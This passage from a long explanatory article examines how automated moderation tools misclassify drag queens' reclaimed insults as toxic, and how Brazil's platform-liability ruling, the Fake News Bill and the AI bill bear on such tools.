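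They acknowledged that each of these has drawbacks. Adding context had made little difference in other experiments. Members of a community disagree with one another, and a newcomer to drag may take a mock insult for malice. A system that uses an author's identity has to record or guess who is queer, which is dangerous information for a platform to hold. Consent isn't a sufficient test, because two homophobes can willingly trade slurs about gay people. Tweets are also public, so a stranger may see a friendly insult without knowing it is friendly. They concluded that automated systems are unlikely to recognize mock impoliteness in every case, and that platforms should keep letting users give direct input on what offends them.

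This largely supports the InternetLab team's diagnosis but makes the problem look harder to fix. The missing context is partly social knowledge that even a human moderator may lack, and collecting more data about users would create the kind of privacy problem Antonialli had spent years working on.

### Have newer systems done better?

Later tests have found similar mistakes in other systems. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes only examples that its creators classified as harmless. They ran the examples through two classifiers and counted any score above 0.5 as toxic. A classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw wrongly marked 7.81 percent of the examples as toxic, and a model built to catch implicit hate speech wrongly marked 31.16 percent. Reclaimed slurs, insults the targeted group has adopted for itself, got the highest scores, but some drag expressions with no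 slur in them, such as "throw shade", could score just as high.

These error rates don't prove bias, because that would require comparing them with the rates for other harmless slang. Work by Rebecca Dorn and colleagues at USC comes closer to proving it. According to USC Viterbi, they found that tweets from less represented gender groups received higher toxicity scores, and that tweets by non-binary users were more likely to be misclassified as toxic.

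The classifiers in these tests mostly learn from labeled examples, as Perspective did. Many newer moderation systems are language models that receive a written policy and apply it to each post. In principle this should help, because a platform can write into the policy that reclaimed slurs are allowed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this idea on 300 social media posts, each containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post, assuming that its author was also a member. The study tested four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose models, with Perspective as an older point of comparison.

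None of the systems agreed reliably with the community's judgment. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between −0.10 and 0.30 overall. They did best on the b-word, the one in Lake's tweet, and worst on the n-word, where nearly all scored below chance. Perspective scored near the bottom. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though the institute designed it for conversations between people and chatbots.

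Chance and Chang then gave the six models that accept instructions a definition of reclaimed and derogatory use. Four improved and two got worse. Google's ShieldGemma, a moderation model, improved most, but mainly because it became more lenient. Its estimated chance of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also let more real abuse through. The models also repeated the definition's wording in their explanations, even when they reached the wrong answer.

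The test is small, and the models in it, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024. Much stronger models have come out since, and they might do better. For the systems tested, though, a clear written rule allowing friendly insults would do little to solve the problem the InternetLab team described, because those systems can't recognize such insults.

### The end of Perspective and the case for automation

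Jigsaw will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

After that date nobody will be able to run the drag queens' tweets through Perspective again. An exact repeat was probably already impossible, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49 percent. The 2019 scores therefore reflect Perspective only as it was then, and some later versions may have given Lake lower toxicity scores.

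The tool's influence will outlast it. Hartmann and colleagues describe how AI developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to filter training text for language models. This removed text that Perspective wrongly marked as toxic. If that text included drag queens' banter, the models had less chance to learn what the banter means. Some developers also used Perspective to evaluate the resulting models. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its developers warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

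Despite these findings, InternetLab did not oppose automated moderation. In a submission on Esperanza Gómez Silva's case against Facebook in Colombia, made after Antonialli's time as director, InternetLab wrote that moderation errors can deepen the silencing that minority groups already face elsewhere, but that platforms could not possibly moderate with people alone. It wanted to keep human review and saw a role for AI in detecting, prioritizing and analyzing posts that may break a platform's rules.

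The argument from scale is persuasive, and laws that require quick removal make it stronger, but it doesn't settle how much software may do before a person reviews a post. A moderator who knows drag can clear Lake's tweet in seconds if the software only puts it in a queue. Human review won't help Lake much if the software hides the tweet first, or if the moderator knows so little about drag that they make the same mistake as Perspective.

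## What has Antonialli said about platform liability, the Fake News Bill and the AI bill?

Antonialli has made no known public statement on the Fake News Bill, the AI bill or the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platform liability. He seems to have left InternetLab before Congress took up either bill. The positions below are therefore those of his former colleagues, other organizations or the companies.

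He came closest to the liability debate in *Deu nos Autos* (roughly, "It's in the case file"), the newspaper column he wrote with Brito Cruz and Valente. In *A internet, as decisões judiciais e você*, Alimonti recommended the column to consumers and listed some of the questions it had covered, including whether a hotel can sue a guest over a bad online review or have the review deleted. That question shows that he followed such disputes, but not which liability rule he preferred.

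### Should a platform wait for a judge?

The hotel example illustrates the excessive removal that the Marco Civil's drafters wanted to prevent with the court order rule. Suppose a guest writes that the rooms had bedbugs, and the hotel tells the review site that this is a lie. The site can't easily check, so without the rule it would probably delete the review even if it was true.

Facebook (2024) defended Article 19 before the Supreme Court, arguing that Congress had legitimately chosen judicial control to guard against abuse and to balance free expression with personal rights such as reputation. Facebook's support is unsurprising, since the rule protected it from damages. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which includes government, business and civil society, had less at stake. Its *Nota pública sobre a constitucionalidade do artigo 19 do Marco Civil* emphasizes that Article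 19 never stopped platforms from moderating content, and that the internet involves thousands of organizations. The range of organizations matters because legal threats can intimidate a small forum with no lawyers more easily than Facebook.

The argument against the rule is that victims may not get harmful content removed quickly. In one of the two cases before the Supreme Court, a woman had found a fake Facebook profile that used her name and photographs. Under Article 19, Facebook could ignore her complaint and owe her nothing for the delay. CELE, an Argentine research center on freedom of expression, reports a similar criticism that the rule limits a quick response to hate speech, election disinformation and child sexual exploitation, where the harm may be irreparable. This criticism still applies despite the steering committee's first point, because a platform that may remove a post may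 also leave it up.

Critics also argued that the companies had changed since 2014. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, contends that people then saw most platforms as mere intermediaries for other people's posts. The companies' own recommendation and moderation decisions now determine what spreads. This is a strong reason to hold a platform liable for posts that it promotes or is paid to show, but a weaker one in the hotel's case, because the site's operator still doesn't know whether there were bedbugs.

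Others complained that platforms removed too much. In September 2021, President Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure that limited social media moderation to a list of illegal content, which did not include misinformation. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* recounts how Congress rejected the measure without a vote on the same night the Supreme Court suspended it.

### The 2025 ruling

Officials had already found ways around Article 19. Ten days before the 2022 presidential runoff, the Superior Electoral Court gave platforms two hours to obey its removal orders. It also let its president, without waiting for a request, order platforms to remove material identical to posts the court had ruled illegal. In 2023 the Ministry of Justice used consumer law to make platforms act against posts encouraging attacks on schools. The ministry said it had asked platforms to remove hundreds of posts,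 accounts and channels, but refused to release the companies' risk reports.

On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, eight to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. According to Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the Internet Civil Framework and expands platform liability*, the majority thought the court order rule no longer did enough to prevent disinformation and crime online. Artigo 19 (2025), the Brazilian branch of the free expression organization Article 19, explains that the court replaced the single rule with several. The main change extended the notice rule in Article 21, which had covered only intimate images.

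| Type of content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Most illegal posts, and fake accounts | If it fails to act after a complaint |
| Defamation and other crimes against honor | If it disobeys a court order |
| Paid ads, boosted posts and bot networks | Even without a complaint, unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Mass circulation of very serious content, such as terrorism or child sexual abuse | If it systematically fails to prevent or remove it |
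| Private messages and email | If it disobeys a court order |

The change makes platforms liable for more, but not for everything. The hotel's complaint would probably count as defamation, so the site could still wait for a judge's decision. The woman with the fake profile would be much better off, because Facebook would risk liability from the time she complained. But someone at the platform now has to decide which rule applies, often from an angry complaint by one side. A hotel that wants a review removed quickly has a reason to call it something other than defamation.

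The rule on very serious content also covers incitement to discrimination based on sexuality or gender identity. That should help drag queens who receive abuse. But a large platform needs software to search its whole service for such posts, and the InternetLab study found that one such tool handled drag queens' own jokes badly. If a platform wrongly removes a post under this rule, the user can ask a judge to restore it, but the platform owes no compensation. So platforms have a financial reason to remove doubtful posts in this category.

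InternetLab responded to the ruling under its new leadership. Massaro and Reis (2025), in *From Shield to Scrutiny*, called the ruling a landmark decision. Their article isn't evidence of Antonialli's opinion, although Massaro had worked with him on the study of police phone searches.

The court asked Congress to write a new law and said its own rules would apply until then. APC wanted that law to come from a participatory process and to include transparency and oversight, to limit excessive removal. By late 2026, people harmed by most kinds of illegal posts had a stronger legal position than before June 2025. It is still unclear whether platforms respond to them faster, or how much lawful speech they now delete.

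### The Fake News Bill and message tracing

The Senate approved the Fake News Bill on 30 June 2020, according to Souza's *Comentários ao PL n° 2.630/2020, o "PL das Fake News"* (2021). The bill's most disputed provision was Article 10, which would have made messaging services keep records of mass forwarding for three months. The rule would have covered any message that more than five users forwarded to groups or mailing lists within 15 days. The records would show who forwarded the message and when, but not its content, and investigators would need a court order to see them. If fewer than 1,000 people received the message, the company would have to destroy the records.

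Suppose a false notice that election day has moved to Monday spreads through family groups on WhatsApp. With a court order, the police could use the records to trace it back toward the accounts that first spread it, without WhatsApp having to read anyone's messages. Investigators had few other ways to find the organizers of such a campaign.

The service can't know in advance which messages will reach 1,000 people, so it has to keep data on all of them. ITS Rio (2021), a technology policy institute, argued that this would weaken encryption and still fail to identify the people behind disinformation campaigns. An organizer can break the forwarding chain by copying the text into a new message. The records would also include people who forwarded the message to ask whether it was true.

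Data Privacy Brasil's *Rastreabilidade, metadados e direitos fundamentais* (2020) examined whether tracing was proportionate and warned of risks to civil liberties. EFF's *Nota técnica da Electronic Frontier Foundation sobre o PL 2630/2020* (2023) also objected to the Senate text's rules on identifying users and on remote access to companies' databases. The objections to tracing seem decisive because it would collect data on ordinary users while its targets could avoid it fairly easily.

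In a 2017 brief on WhatsApp, signed three years before the Senate vote, Antonialli opposed backdoors in encryption and recommended metadata as an alternative to reading messages. Tracing also relies on metadata, so the brief could be used to argue for or against Article 10.

One of InternetLab's directors testified to a congressional inquiry into fake news, according to a transcript from Brazil's Senate. The witness described how changes in the way people get information were affecting political campaigns, the subject of the witness's doctorate. That was Brito Cruz's field, so the witness was probably him rather than Antonialli. The testimony described the problem but gave no opinion on the Senate's text.

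### The 2023 version and the companies' campaign

The Chamber of Deputies, Congress's lower house, changed the bill substantially. The 2021 draft focused on transparency, self-regulation and fair procedures for users whose posts a platform removes. On 8 January 2023, supporters of Bolsonaro attacked government buildings in Brasília, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's new government made platform regulation a priority. Another version appeared in April, days before a planned vote.

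The April version dropped tracing and set up a procedure for messaging services to preserve data. It required platforms to disclose ads and bots and explain their moderation decisions, and it made them liable for harm caused by ads. When a serious risk was imminent, the authorities could start a 30-day crisis protocol, during which a platform could be liable for failing in its duty of care. That duty covered content that "may constitute" crimes such as terrorism, racial discrimination or offenses against children. This wording was broad because it is often hard to tell whether a social media post is a crime.

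Companies fought the bill in public. Just below its Brazilian search box, Google linked to a blog post arguing that the bill would let a government body control what Brazilians see online. Telegram messaged its users that the bill would give the government "censorship powers". The news site Brasil de Fato (2023) reported that Deltan Dallagnol, an opposition member of Congress, listed six Bible verses that people would supposedly no longer be able to post.

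The Bible claim was far-fetched, but Google's had some basis. The bill named no agency to enforce it, so the president could have given the job to any government department. That department could have imposed fines of up to 50 million reais per violation and temporarily suspended a service. The bill's supporters also had a reasonable complaint, because Google was using the most visited page in the country to campaign on a law about its own power, and they had nothing comparable.

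Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes then intervened on his own initiative. He ordered Google to remove its post, and Meta and Spotify to remove ads that called the proposal "the censorship bill". He also ordered Telegram to send its users a text he had written accusing the company of disinformation, or face a 72-hour ban. The companies complied. Moraes may have wanted to protect the debate, but ordering companies to withdraw opinions about a pending bill made the critics' fear of censorship look more credible.

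The vote did not take place, and the bill was still pending in December 2023. The government tried to save one part, which would make platforms pay for news, by moving it to a copyright bill, but that bill stalled too, over what streaming services should pay artists. The Chamber does not appear to have passed the Fake News Bill since. On 3 December 2026 it approved a bill on large technology companies, but Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, describes rules on competition, such as stopping platforms from favoring their own products.

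Congress did not pass the bill, which left the Supreme Court to make similar choices. Like the bill's 2023 version, the Court's ruling makes platforms responsible for ads and gives them a duty of care over the most serious content.

### What the AI bill would do

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the AI bill in 2023. The original text, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, including systems that exploit people's age or disability to make them harm themselves, and unfair or disproportionate social scoring by the state. Police could use live facial recognition in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's permission.

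The next tier, high risk, covers 14 kinds of use, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation. Companies would have to assess the impact of these systems and take extra precautions. The same technology can fall into different tiers depending on its use. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low risk for unlocking a phone but high risk for monitoring crowds.

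Pacheco's text also gives rights to anyone an AI system affects, whatever the system's tier. They are entitled to know in advance that they are dealing with AI, and to get an explanation of a decision within 15 days, a deadline the company may extend once. If the decision significantly affects their interests, they can contest it and ask for a human to review it. That would restore much of what Bolsonaro's veto removed from the LGPD, but a company could refuse human review if it proved that such a review was impossible.

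The Senate approved a substitute text of the AI bill on 10 December 2024, and FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, based its guide to the bill on that text. Before the vote, ITS Rio complained in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) that the time for comments on an earlier draft was short, and asked for broader public participation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that Brazil needed regulation to keep AI from reproducing structural discrimination. Paula Guedes, a member of the coalition's AI working group, told Brasil de Fato that the approved text guaranteed a minimum of safety and that the Chamber should consider further changes. InternetLab has no known statement on the bill, and the coalition's position does not necessarily represent InternetLab's.

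### How the bill would classify a moderation tool

Suppose a platform in Brazil buys a tool like Perspective to hide posts automatically, and the tool hides a post in which a drag queen in São Paulo congratulates a friend with an affectionate insult. Under Pacheco's text, the tool is an AI system because its predictions influence what people see. The developer is the supplier and the platform is the operator, and both have duties.

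Before selling the tool, the developer must assess its risk and keep a record. None of the bans applies, and content moderation isn't among the 14 high-risk uses, so the developer would probably put the tool in the lowest tier. The drag queen's lawyer could argue that the platform is an essential service, which would make a system that cuts off access to it high risk. That argument seems weak for one hidden post, but it would be stronger if she had lost an account she needed for work.

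The regulator could disagree with the developer and reclassify the tool, which would make an impact assessment compulsory. It could also add moderation tools in general to the high-risk list, after a public consultation and a study of the costs and benefits. Meeting one criterion would be enough for listing, and moderation tools meet several because they operate on a huge scale, can restrict people's rights and may discriminate.

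Even in the lowest tier, the platform would have to tell users that it moderates with AI and explain why the tool hid the post. The text also bans AI that discriminates indirectly, through criteria that look neutral. If the tool gives high scores to the word "gay", as Perspective did, she would have a strong complaint. Her right to human review is less certain, because a judge might find that one hidden post doesn't significantly affect her interests.

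She would have less need of a right to review if the tool had only queued her post for human reviewers, a use Brito Cruz describes, because a person would already have made the decision.

This example uses the 2023 text, and the Senate's changes could alter the result. If the final law gives the rights to an explanation and human review only to people affected by high-risk systems, she loses both unless it lists moderation as high-risk. If it leaves moderation to separate legislation, the regulator may be unable to add it to the list. The same uncertainty applies to the systems that recommend posts on social media. Pacheco's high-risk list didn't mention them, so if senators dropped them, it was from a later draft.

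### Where the AI bill stands

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the senators.

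By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies had no general AI law to follow but still had to meet the electoral court's strict AI rules for the campaign. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) described its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders. No Chamber vote had been reported by early December 2026.
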